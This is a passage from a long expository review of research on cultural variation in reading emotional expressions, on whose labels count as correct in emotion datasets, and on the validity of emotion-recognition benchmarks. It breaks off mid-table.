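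Participants then named their piles. Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words each, while the Himba used 0.8 and more often named an action, such as laughing or looking at something. Gendron and colleagues conclude that the Himba saw behaviour where Americans saw states of mind. But a person who calls a pile "laughing" may still know that people who laugh are usually happy. Free naming reflects how people like to talk about others as well as what they perceive, so it probably understates agreement, just as offering a short list of words overstates it. According to Ekman, people in literate cultures still agreed about most emotions when Izard let them choose their own words in his early research, which suggests that agreement doesn't depend entirely on the list.

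In the early expeditions, interpreters may have passed on the answers they thought the visitors wanted. To avoid needing interpreters, Carlos Crivelli, who led the study of judo winners, and the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo learned the language of the Trobriand Islands in Papua New Guinea. Jarillo spent 21 months there and Crivelli seven. For *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016), they asked 68 Trobriand children and adolescents to point to which of six faces showed someone feeling a given emotion. They gave the same task to 36 young Mwani people on an island in Mozambique and 113 children in Madrid. The Spanish children chose the predicted face on 83 to 100 per cent of trials, but the other two groups matched even the smile to happiness less than 60 per cent of the time.

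*Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (Crivelli and colleagues, 2017) allows the cleanest comparison of methods because it used the same faces for both. Trobriand adolescents saw five photographs that Ekman had taken of Fore people's spontaneous expressions and published with an emotion label for each. One group answered in their own words, and another chose from a short list.

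| People | Task | Agreement with the predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Fore, 1969, answering in Pidgin | Choose a word for a posed face | 99% for happiness, 29–56% for the others |
| Fore adults, 1971 | Hear a story, choose one of three faces | 86–100% for happiness, 28–89% for the others |
| Trobriand, 2016 | Hear a word, point to one of six faces | 58% for happiness, 7–46% for the others |
| Mwani, 2016 | Hear a word, point to one of six faces | 56% for happiness, 22–53% for the others |
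| Trobriand, 2017 | Choose from a short list for a spontaneous face | 13–38% |
| Trobriand, 2017 | Name a spontaneous face freely | 0–16% |

In the last two rows, the list raised agreement, which supports the critics' view of method. But it didn't raise it far, and the 2016 Trobriand and Mwani figures come from a task about as constrained as the early ones, so something besides free naming must explain the gap between the old and new studies. It could be the number of alternatives, the interpreters, or real differences between the Fore and the others. The samples are also small. In another study by Crivelli's team, all 36 Trobriand adolescents who matched emotion words to faces chose the smile for happiness, so even agreement on smiles has ranged from 58 to 100 per cent in one archipelago.

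In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (2016), Crivelli, Russell and colleagues found that Trobrianders often matched the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful to anger, and that 69 per cent matched it to threat. They then asked 58 other Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent chose the gasping face and 16 per cent the scowl, while the Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47 per cent. A Western observer who thought a gasping Trobriander was afraid might walk towards someone who was warning them off. The photographs showed Western faces, and Trobrianders might read a neighbour's gasp differently, although the researchers note that Maori performers use a similar face, with the tongue out, to intimidate in ceremonial dances.

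*Universality Reconsidered* (Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett, 2018) reviews the studies of small-scale societies and finds that people everywhere seem to perceive valence and activation. Trobrianders largely agreed with Americans about how pleasant and how activated the Fore faces looked, but disagreed about the emotions. A model that only rated a face as unpleasant and tense would have a better chance of matching observers in an unfamiliar culture than one that chose between "afraid" and "angry".

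Ekman reasonably objects in *Facial expressions* (1999) that most critics treat anything short of total agreement as evidence of cultural difference, whereas he requires only agreement above chance. In a study of the Dioula of Burkina Faso, which Crivelli and Jarillo's team discuss, people chose the predicted label 47.5 per cent of the time, well above the 12.5 per cent expected by chance, though only 30 per cent did so for fear. Such results support the claim that faces carry some shared information, but they would not justify assuming that a model's label matches what local people would say, because more than half of the Dioula participants' answers differed from the prediction.

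### The advantage of judging one's own group

Most people whose faces reach a commercial system live in countries that have extensive contact with one another, so the studies of isolated societies may exaggerate the problem. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady pooled the wider literature in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002). Observers recognised emotions above chance in every kind of comparison, but they did better when the person in the photograph came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. According to *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page of notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, the meta-analysis covered 87 articles and more than 22,000 people. Observers' agreement averaged just below 80 per cent for faces from their own culture and 68 per cent for faces from others, so errors rose by about half, from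 a little over 20 per cent to 32 per cent.

People's advantage in judging expressions from their own group shrank when the two groups lived in the same nation or had more contact, which Elfenbein and Ambady measured partly by telephone traffic. This suggests that people learn to read other groups' expressions through contact. Members of minorities also judged the majority's faces better than the majority judged theirs. Software trained on majority observers' judgments might therefore make more mistakes about minority employees, but studies of human judges cannot establish the size of that gap.

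These percentages come mostly from posed faces, which raise observers' scores across cultures. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* reports three studies, with some 2,400 participants in all, in which both Western and non-Western observers recognised emotions much better from posed faces than from spontaneous ones.

Voices show a similar in-group advantage. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020), a meta-analysis of 37 studies, found that listeners recognised many emotions above chance in speakers from other cultures but did better with speakers from their own. Disa Sauter had found in an earlier study that the Himba recognised specific emotions in vocal sounds, but Gendron and colleagues (2015) found that they could tell only whether a sound was positive or negative. Sauter replied with a reanalysis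 intended to rule out the possibility that her participants had relied on that distinction alone. Evidence from small-scale societies supports universality more strongly for bodily expressions. *Beyond Face Value* (2021), by Witkower, Hill and colleagues, found that the Mayangna of Nicaragua reliably recognised bodily expressions of anger, fear and sadness, with high rates for anger and sadness.

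### The case for shared expressions

The evidence that expressions are universal is stronger for the facial movements people make than for what those movements mean. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely shared and that posed ones vary more. All four studies of only posed expressions found cultural differences, as did 8 of 14 studies of spontaneous ones. The differences in spontaneous expressions were mostly in how often or how strongly people moved their faces. For example, athletes at the 2004 Olympics first reacted to victory and defeat with similar expressions whatever their country, but within a few seconds those from more collectivist countries were masking their expressions more than others.

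In an older experiment from the same review, culture mattered most when a high-status experimenter was in the room. Japanese and American students otherwise made similar faces while watching distressing films, but in the experimenter's presence the Japanese students covered their feelings with smiles and the Americans did not. Customer service and job interviews are more like the situation with the experimenter present. Much of this research compares reactions to the same event without checking that people felt the same. Similar faces after a lost match could reflect both similar feelings and similar ways of expressing them, and the comparison can't separate the two.

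In the largest study of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues analysed three million online videos from 144 countries. They used one neural network to label facial expressions and another to classify the social context, such as a wedding, a sports match or fireworks. Each of 16 expressions tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70 per cent of those associations held across 12 world regions.

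According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the researchers trained the expression network to reproduce 273,599 emotion ratings that English-speaking raters in India gave to 186,744 short YouTube clips. When the network labels a face in Brazil or Japan "awe", the label means that the face resembles faces those raters called awe. It does not show that Brazilian or Japanese observers would agree, or that the person felt awe.

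This training would probably make cultures look more alike than they are. The network has only 16 labels, so any movement peculiar to one region must be given the nearest label or ignored. A face that signals a threat in the Trobriand Islands and one that signals fear in Spain could receive the same label. But such errors are unlikely to explain the study's result, because if the network simply mislabelled foreign faces, the link between expressions and contexts should weaken, and it held in every region. The main exception would be if the raters' judgements reflected the setting as well as the face. A rater who can see a wedding cake may be readier to call a smile joyful, and a network could learn some of that association. On balance, the study is good evidence that similar-looking faces occur in similar situations, but much weaker evidence about what the faces mean to local people.

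In the preprint *Culture shapes how we feel, not how we express*, 7,633 people in 16 countries watched silent, emotionally evocative videos in private, recorded themselves by webcam and reported their feelings using 48 categories. Feelings differed clearly between distant regions, such as South America, Asia and Europe, and were similar in neighbouring ones. But when people reported the same feeling, their average facial expressions were highly consistent across countries, sexes and ages. If that holds up, emotion recognition software could look for the same signs of amusement in Lima and Seoul, but it could not assume that a film or an insult has the same effect everywhere.

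The strength of the result depends on the software that measured the faces, described in the abstract only as "a dynamic machine learning model". If the model scored muscle movements, the finding is about movement and depends little on how people judge emotion. If it learned from human ratings of emotion, as the network in the *Nature* study did, "consistent" would mean that the faces looked alike to the raters, and the software could have missed national differences that they would not notice. Repeating the analysis with coded action units, or with networks trained on raters from different countries, would show which is the case.

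The study's design also limits the conclusion in two ways. People watched alone, so they had little reason to follow the display rules that produced the differences between Japanese and American students. And the consistency is in averages, which can match across 16 countries even when a person's face is a poor guide to their feelings.

Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, more directly addressed the problem of relying on one country's raters. In six countries, 5,833 people imitated the expressions in 4,659 photographs and rated them, in their own language, on 48 emotions and mental states. The researchers, several of them at Hume AI, trained a network to predict each culture's own ratings from the facial movements. They found 28 dimensions of meaning, with strong evidence that 21 were universal, while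 the rest varied by culture. This is the best support for shared meaning among large, connected societies, though participants again worked from categories the researchers had chosen. It is also consistent with *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which found that many facial movements differed in intensity in Japan but accompanied similar feelings.

### What models know about other cultures

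Recent tests of general-purpose models have mostly covered the emotions that situations or images evoke in people from a given culture. These tests provide evidence of whether models know that feelings differ across cultures, but only indirect evidence of whether models can read faces.

The simplest fix for cultural bias is to name the culture in the prompt. *CULEMO* (2025), a text-only benchmark, tried this by telling models "You live in" a given country before asking what emotion a situation would cause. GPT-4 gave the same emotion when the researchers changed the country. Its best result was 65 per cent accuracy for Mexico, while the much smaller Ministral-8B reached 72 per cent for Germany, so size did not guarantee cultural knowledge. The language of the prompt also affected accuracy, and models did worse on cultures whose languages have little training text. GPT-4 is several generations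 old, and newer models may respond better to a named country.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a harder test built entirely from scenarios that evoke different emotions in different cultures. It has 10,962 items in seven languages, including 2,800 that combine text and images, and 14 emotion categories. Among the 17 models tested, those that answered more consistently across languages were not better at matching the emotions of the people who speak them. Consistency can even guarantee mistakes. Suppose four of the seven language groups would feel joy at a scene, two sadness and one awe. A model that answers "joy" in all seven languages would be wrong for three groups.

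Scores on CEDAR aren't error rates for ordinary use, because Dai and colleagues left out situations on which cultures agree. They used language models' provisional labels to find scenarios that divide cultures and only then asked people for the correct answers, so they may also have missed cultural differences that those labels didn't reflect.

*ArtECulture* (2026) tested models' judgements of images for three cultures and found gaps between the cultures that the language of the prompt could not fully explain. The paper attributes the rest to a bias towards Western cultural knowledge. Asking Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open-weight model, to reason step by step raised its overall accuracy by only 0.74 percentage points and lowered its accuracy for Arabic. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, improved the results for all three cultures, and the gains carried over to CEDAR's items with images.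 Models seem to lack relevant cultural knowledge that a better prompt can't supply.

None of these three benchmarks compares a model's reading of a face with the readings of observers from several cultures. Such a test could include the gasping face, but a model that answered "threat" when the prompt named the Trobriand Islands might only be repeating Crivelli's published result. Faces from communities that psychologists haven't yet written about would make a fairer test.

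## Whose judgment counts as the correct answer

To test a model on the gasping face, a researcher must first decide which answer is correct. It could be "threat", which most Trobrianders would choose, "fear", as Westerners usually call it, or whatever the person in the photograph says they felt. Every emotion dataset depends on a choice like this, which determines what claim a high score can support. Machine-learning researchers usually call the chosen answers "ground truth", a term that can lead readers to mistake strangers' votes for a record of what the person felt.

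### Where labels come from

Some researchers tell people which emotion to act and use the instruction as the label. The 1,287 clips in eNTERFACE'05, for example, contain sentences that its makers wrote to express one of six emotions, so the words often reveal the label. An instruction is evidence of what speakers were trying to convey, but not of how well they conveyed it.

For most large datasets, observers supply the labels. MELD consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*, and CMU-MOSEI of unscripted online videos in which people give their opinions. CMU-MOSEI's annotators rated the intensity of six emotions, but researchers often want one answer per clip. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) kept only the strongest emotion, so a speaker rated mostly angry and a little sad counts as angry. The dissertation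 *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) points out that people perceive different emotions depending on whether they see a face, hear a voice or read a text. Labels from people who watched a video may therefore be wrong for a model that receives only the audio.

The other possible judge is the person in the recording. Self-reports are scarce, partly because researchers who gather videos from the internet can't easily ask the speakers how they felt. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, say they know of only two audio datasets in which speakers rated their own valence and activation.

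The emotion a speaker was told to act can differ from the one listeners choose by vote. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) examines Emozionalmente, a set of 6,902 clips in which 431 Italian speakers acted six emotions and a neutral state. Five listeners judged each clip. Individual listeners named the emotion the speaker had been told to act 66 per cent of the time, and the most popular of the five answers matched it for 79 per cent of clips. Voting helped because listeners' individual mistakes tended to cancel out. The 66 per cent figure is the better guide to what a single listener, such as a customer on the phone, hears.

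### Two measures of agreement

A simple percentage can exaggerate agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two observers each label 100 clips of calls, and each calls 90 of them "neutral" and 10 "annoyed". They disagree about 12 clips, so they agree about 88 per cent. But if they had handed out the same labels at random, they would have disagreed about only 18 clips or so. Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes as a measure of how far researchers can trust such data, takes chance into account:

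α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so here α is 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It can fall below 0 if the sample is very small or the observers disagree systematically, as *The emotions that we perceive in music* (2019) explains. For ratings on a scale, a researcher can count a large difference as more disagreement than a small one. Many social scientists rely on data only when α is at least 0.8, and draw tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

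The listeners in Emozionalmente reached an alpha of 0.476. Removing the votes that listeners had flagged for poor sound raised this only to 0.501, so bad recordings explain little of the disagreement. These labels are too unreliable to use by the usual standard, but such values are common in emotion research. A higher alpha would not settle whose judgment should count. Giordano and colleagues distinguish a label's reliability from its authority, meaning whether it should define success for a given task. Even if five listeners all agreed that an actor sounds afraid, a researcher still would not know whether the actor was afraid.

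For ratings of valence and activation, most researchers compare a model with its labels using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). An ordinary correlation shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The CCC also penalises differences in their average and spread:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here *x* and *y* are the two sets of ratings, μ is an average, σ a standard deviation and ρ the ordinary correlation. The CCC runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the two ratings in every pair are identical. Suppose a worker rates her valence in four calls as 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a nine-point scale, and a model predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect, because each prediction is half her rating. But the predictions average 2.5 where her ratings average 5, and they are only half as spread out. The variances are 5 and 1.25, so the top of the fraction is 2 × √5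 × √1.25 = 5, the bottom is 5 + 1.25 + 2.5² = 12.5, and the CCC is 0.4. A model that predicted 5 for every call would be closer to her ratings on average, but its CCC would be 0, because its predictions would not change when her ratings did.

Researchers also use the CCC to train models. *Improving Personalisation in Valence and Arousal Prediction using Data Augmentation* (2024), for example, minimises 1 − CCC during training. If observers supplied the ratings, a model trained this way learns to reproduce their judgments, including the average and spread of their ratings.

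### Trained on observers, tested on speakers

El-Tawil and her co-authors at the University of Michigan asked whether such a model could predict what speakers say about themselves. They trained models on MSP-Podcast, which contains 151,654 segments of natural speech from podcasts, rated by observers. WavLM used the sound of the voice, while Longformer and ModernBERT used transcripts. They also tried two general-purpose language models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, without further training.

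They tested the models on two datasets with self-reports. For MuSE, 28 people recorded monologues, averaging about two minutes, in answer to questions such as what they were most grateful for. Nearly all did this once during final exams and once afterwards. They rated their own valence and activation after each monologue, and crowd workers rated shorter clips of the same recordings. IEMOCAP consists of acted conversations, and its speakers rated themselves later, while watching the recordings. The table gives the CCC for the speech model and for the human observers.

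| Dataset and scale | Speech model against observers | Speech model against speakers | Observers against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

On MuSE, the speech model predicted observers' ratings of activation well but failed to predict the speakers' own. Text models did little better on the speakers' self-ratings, with a best score of 0.13. For valence, the text models predicted observers' ratings well (ModernBERT scored 0.64) but reached only about 0.3 on self-ratings. Further training on IEMOCAP's self-reports raised Longformer's valence score on whole monologues from 0.32 to 0.34 but cut WavLM's from 0.26 to 0.04, a drop the researchers attributed to IEMOCAP's acted speech.

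The last column of the table explains much of the failure. The observers did not agree with the speakers about activation either, and their agreement on valence was 0.35, the same as the best model result for valence on MuSE. A model that copied the observers perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so a larger model trained on more observer labels would probably come closer to the observers but not to the speakers. On IEMOCAP, however, agreement between observers and speakers on valence was 0.78 and the models reached only about 0.4, so models might still improve there.

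A combined score can hide large differences between a model's results for valence and activation. *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, averages the two CCCs into an overall figure. On MuSE, the speech model had some success with valence (0.26) and almost none with activation (0.03), but its average would be about 0.14.

It is less clear why activation fares so badly. Listeners judge it mainly from the energy in a voice, and a person can be tense or exhausted without sounding so. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, who introduced MuSE, reported in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) that listeners who heard clips in random order gave students nearly the same average activation rating during exams (3.63) as in the weeks after (3.61). The listeners' ratings were also further from the speakers' own during exams (2.03 points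 on average, against 1.82). This fits hidden tension but doesn't prove it, since the speakers gave one rating for a whole monologue and the listeners rated clips of about twelve seconds. Either way, a calm voice on a recorded call is weak evidence that the worker feels calm.

The better models, however, predicted valence more accurately on samples rated as personally significant to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues suspected that people show their feelings more openly when they talk about something that matters to them, so they had gpt-oss-20B score each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance, based partly on whether the content was real or hypothetical, and personal or external. On samples that scored 5, the CCC for valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the better models. The highest figure on MuSE, 0.8, came from gpt-oss-20B itself, which reached 0.49 at level 4 and close to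 zero at levels 1 and 2. Their idea is plausible, since one of MuSE's questions asks which possession people would rescue from a burning house, and few speakers probably had strong feelings about a hypothetical fire.

But a language model, gpt-oss-20B, assigned those significance scores, and the researchers only checked a random tenth of them for obvious errors. The same model also made the best predictions, so its top level may partly consist of the transcripts that were easiest for it to interpret. Two of the other models did about as well at that level, which makes this less worrying. The range of feeling is a harder problem. The researchers report that significance barely correlates with valence (0.01 on MuSE) and infer that the scores capture more than how intense the valence is. But the correlation would also be near zero if significant topics made some people very happy and others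 very unhappy. Ratings would then be more spread out at the top level, and the CCC tends to be higher when ratings vary more. MuSE has only 273 monologues to divide among the five levels, so the 0.8 result needs repeating on a larger set with human judges of significance.

### Customers, authors and their readers

The same gap appears in writing, where researchers can more easily collect people's own labels. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) recruited 179 Dutch speakers to play customers in twelve written chats each, about topics such as flights and online orders. The researchers told participants that they were talking to an automated agent, but student workers typed the replies and steered some chats towards a bad ending. Afterwards, participants labelled their own messages from the first chat, choosing from "neutral" and 11 emotion labels, including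 "emotion label not found". Three observers labelled the same messages.

Alpha was 0.61 among the observers but averaged only 0.21 between an observer and the participant. Gratitude accounts for part of the difference. Observers agreed about it almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.96, but their labels overlapped with the participants' by only 28 per cent. Labat and colleagues suspect that observers relied on phrases such as "thank you", which customers often type simply to end a chat. Observers also missed emotions that participants reported. In more than 70 per cent of the cases where anyone chose relief, fear or admiration, only the participant did. To an employer who wants to measure customers' feelings from chat logs, an alpha of 0.96 would look like proof that the gratitude score works, but it mostly shows that people can recognise expressions of thanks.

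Part of the gap comes from things other than what the participants felt. The observers had been trained in what the labels meant and the participants had not, so the two groups may have used a word like "desire" differently. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and nobody saw or heard them.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 real social media posts from 123 people in the United States. These people labelled their own posts, choosing every emotion they believed each post expressed from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Li and colleagues describe these labels as the writers' private states, but the question was about expressed emotion, so a person who hid her sadness behind a cheerful post could truthfully answer "joy". Six observers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other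 three differed from the writer in at least two of these.

Measured against the authors' own labels, majority votes by the similar observers had an average F1 of 0.32 across the emotions, and those by the dissimilar observers 0.28. A majority vote among five language models from 2024 scored 0.40. The models did better than the similar observers because they named more emotions. They identified 50 per cent of the emotions that authors had chosen, compared with 29 per cent for the similar observers, but about 38 per cent of the labels were right in both cases. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. Observers and models did well when a post contained a word such as "happy", and badly when it gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

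In Mult²EMo, Bagdon and colleagues' dataset of 7,200 social media posts, the majority vote of three readers scored an F1 of 0.48 against the emotion the writers expressed, compared with 0.47 for individual readers. Voting had corrected many mistakes about Italian actors, but it corrected almost none here. A vote can't correct errors that readers share, and on joy the readers had an F1 of 0.82 against one another but only 0.58 against the writers.

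Many of the shared errors probably come from what the authors left out of their posts. The researchers asked both authors and readers to describe the event behind each post and compared the descriptions. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter of posts where the descriptions were least alike and 0.61 in the quarter where they were most alike. In about 10 per cent of posts, the main emotion the author expressed differed from the main one the event had caused. On those posts, readers' F1 was 0.25 lower and the model's was 0.21 lower. Authors tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they hadn't had.

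Models did no better than this would suggest. CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, scored 0.51 after training on the post writers' own labels, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal language model, scored 0.49 without that training. Replacing the posts' images with random ones lowered CLIP's score only from 0.51 to 0.50. The images did contain information, since a version of CLIP that saw only the images scored 0.30, against 0.12 with random ones. But they added almost nothing to what the model got from the text, a pattern found in other multimodal systems too. Replacing the post's text with the writer's description of the event raised the score to 0.60. Much of what a reader needs is therefore missing from the post, and no model can recover all of it from the post alone.

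### How far to trust a self-report

Supporters of observer labels have good grounds to object that self-reports are no gold standard. A low score against self-reports might mean that the speakers were wrong about their own emotions.

One weakness of asking people to label their own emotions is that they may misremember them. Labat's participants finished all twelve chats, which took about an hour and a half, before labelling the first. Participants in Mult²EMo had to recall an event and the feelings it caused, and Bagdon and colleagues warn that poor recall and the wish to look good could have distorted the answers.

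The choice of emotion words also affects people's answers. In a pilot study, Labat's team gave people 16 emotion words, and several complained that "relief" was missing. The team added it, but some participants in the main study still chose "emotion label not found", which no observer did. A fixed list suits observers, who need only the closest word, better than people describing their own feelings, who may know that none of the words is right. Some people also find it hard to name their feelings at all, a difficulty that psychologists call alexithymia, and their reports may be vague or wrong however carefully a researcher asks.

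Timing can change what a self-report measures. MuSE's speakers rated themselves straight after speaking, whereas IEMOCAP's speakers watched themselves on video first. People who watch a recording of themselves see and hear what an observer does, and may revise their memory to fit. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably why IEMOCAP's speakers agree so much better with observers (0.78 against 0.35 for valence). IEMOCAP is also acted and its speakers rated short segments, so the gap may have other causes. Still, it suggests that a developer could raise a model's score against self-reports by asking people later, after showing them the footage. A score against "self-report" means little unless the developer also says when and how people reported.

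The most basic problem is that nobody can check from outside whether a label matches the author's inner state. For this reason, Li and colleagues kept author labels that looked spurious.

How much of the gap could bad self-reports explain? Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Suppose that people's reports of the same moment would correlate at only 0.5 if a researcher asked twice, and that the observers' averages have a reliability of 0.9. Even if observers read feelings perfectly, the two measures would then correlate at √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.67. Treating MuSE's 0.35 for valence as a correlation and dividing it by 0.67 gives a corrected figure of roughly 0.5. Errors in self-reports could well hide a moderate link between what observers see and what people feel. But the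 self-report reliability of 0.5 is a guess, and Alan Cowen's team, who studied faces by webcam, had no way to estimate it either.

In MuSE, the concordance correlation (CCC) between observers' and speakers' ratings of activation was slightly negative. Random error can't explain this, because it pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't reverse it. Either the two groups were rating different things or the speakers were systematically wrong.

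The strongest objection to relying on self-reports is that they may be systematically wrong. A supervisor sometimes notices that a worker is angry before the worker admits it, even to herself. But showing that the supervisor was right would require independent evidence, such as what the worker did next or how she described the call a week later. Agreement among several supervisors wouldn't be enough, since Mult²EMo's readers agreed with one another and still missed what the authors meant. Faults in self-reports lower confidence in every claim about felt emotion, but they don't make observer labels evidence of what someone felt.

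### What a split vote preserves

Most dataset builders treat disagreement among observers as error, and remove it by taking the most popular answer or discarding the clips on which people disagree. In Jaiswal's experiment with MuSE, one group of crowd workers heard the clips in random order, and another heard each monologue's clips in sequence. The workers who heard the sequence came slightly closer to the speakers' own ratings on both scales, but they agreed less with one another, and a model predicted their valence labels less accurately. Choosing the procedure with more agreement and better model scores would therefore have produced labels further from the speakers' own ratings. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest using the spread of ratings as the correct answer instead of the average.

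In Emozionalmente, listeners were unanimous about 1,792 of the 6,902 clips, and in each of those clips their answer matched the emotion the speaker had been told to act. The winning answer matched the instruction less often as the vote became more divided, falling to 48 per cent when it had only two of the five votes and no other answer tied with it. The winning answer's share of the vote is therefore evidence of how clearly the speaker conveyed the emotion, and a single label leaves that evidence out.

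Most of the 21 possible pairs of categories were rarely confused, but three pairs (fear with sadness, joy with surprise, and disgust with sadness) made up about 40 per cent of the cases in which the winning vote differed from the instruction. Careless clicking would have spread the errors more evenly. The models most often confused the same three pairs.

A distribution of labels keeps each answer's share of the votes. If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the correct answer becomes 60 per cent joy and 40 per cent surprise. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from those shares by adding up the squared differences, so lower is better. A model that gives joy 100 per cent is right by the single label "joy", but its Brier score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. A model that gives surprise 55 per cent and joy 45 is wrong by the single label, but its Brier score is only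 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Single labels handle ties even worse, because a rule has to pick the winner. In this study, a tie went to whichever emotion came first in the list.

Giordano and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of three existing speech models, some on the winning label and others on the full distribution of votes. Both kinds picked the winner about equally well, at 73.1 and 73.6 per cent on average across the emotions, but training on the distributions cut the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.162. The change would make little difference to a company that wants software to choose one label per call. It would matter more for a service that should hold back when listeners would be divided, because a model trained on single labels is worse at predicting when they would be.

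With only five votes per clip, some of the spread is luck. If 80 per cent of all Italian listeners would hear joy in a clip, a panel of five would still split three to two in favour of joy about one time in five. More votes per clip could separate clips that divide the public from clips that drew an unusual panel.

A distribution also omits who cast each vote, which a dataset could easily record. When two communities agree internally but disagree with each other, their pooled votes can look like general uncertainty, as could happen if Trobrianders and Spaniards labelled the gasping face together. A model trained on the pooled votes would then answer "perhaps fear, perhaps threat" for everyone, although either community could have given a firmer answer.

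## What benchmark scores show

Once the makers of a dataset have decided whose judgment counts, they can turn the dataset into a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, and score any model on it. A model's score can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024, named the intended emotion in 86 per cent of a set of posed photographs but scored 28 per cent on a set of video clips. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that software reads emotions very well or hardly at all. How well either score supports a claim about people depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

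### From a score to a claim

Psychologists learned to examine such reasoning while testing intelligence and personality. When Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955, they treated it as one of several kinds of validity. Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that the other kinds, such as how well a test covers its subject, all supply evidence about what a score means and how people may use it. Cronbach came to agree, according to *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), and Michael Kane developed the idea further. In Kane's approach, a tester states the claim, lists every inference between the score and the claim, and looks for evidence for each one.

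Denny Borsboom argues instead that a test measures something only if the thing is real and causes the scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts this position with Messick's and Kane's, and reports a complaint that theirs spreads validity over so many considerations that nobody can say where a tester has established it. For emotion, whether a test can meet Borsboom's condition depends on the theorists' dispute over what emotions are. If anger is a population of unlike episodes, as constructionists hold, there may be no single state to cause a score. Kane's approach lets testing go ahead before that dispute is settled, provided that the tester says which claim is being tested.

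*Measurement and Fairness* (Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, 2021) brought this tradition to machine learning. It argues that some of the harm caused by software arises because developers measure a convenient stand-in, such as arrests, and treat it as the thing they care about, such as crime. It is easy to make the same mistake with emotion benchmarks. If a company offers a benchmark score as proof that its model can tell what callers feel, its argument has at least five steps.

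| Link | What has to be true | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test items resemble the situations in the claim | Every clip comes from television drama |
| Labels | The agreed answers record what the claim is about | Strangers' votes stand in for callers' feelings |
| Scoring | Better performance, and nothing else, raises the score | Lucky guesses earn credit |
| Generalisation | Success on these items carries over to new ones | The model saw the answers in training |
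| Use | The score is good enough for the decision that rests on it | A manager disciplines one worker on the strength of an average |

Some failures are hard to find because they can raise or lower a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) repeats Messick's warning that factors unrelated to the ability being tested may help or hinder a test-taker. A studio audience's laughter could help a model spot a joke it would have missed from the actor's delivery alone. A model that reads a scene correctly but gives its answer in the wrong format loses the mark.

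### Five benchmarks

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 tasks from 12 existing datasets, ranging from the emotions in actors' singing to sarcasm. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also requires models to give reasons for their answers. Both benchmarks concern the people in the recording. *MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026) tests evoked emotion, using people's reports of what they felt when they looked at an image. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers both expressed and evoked emotion, with each video assigned in advance to test one or the other. *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives models two written descriptions of a person's emotional state and checks whether they choose the one that people preferred.

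| Benchmark | Test items | Who supplied the answers | Task and scoring | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench-M | 5,646 recordings | The original datasets, with a check by three graduate students | Choose a label (accuracy) or explain a laugh (a language model grades it) | Gemini 3.0 Pro 70.5, GPT-5.2 66.5; guessing earns 25.4 |
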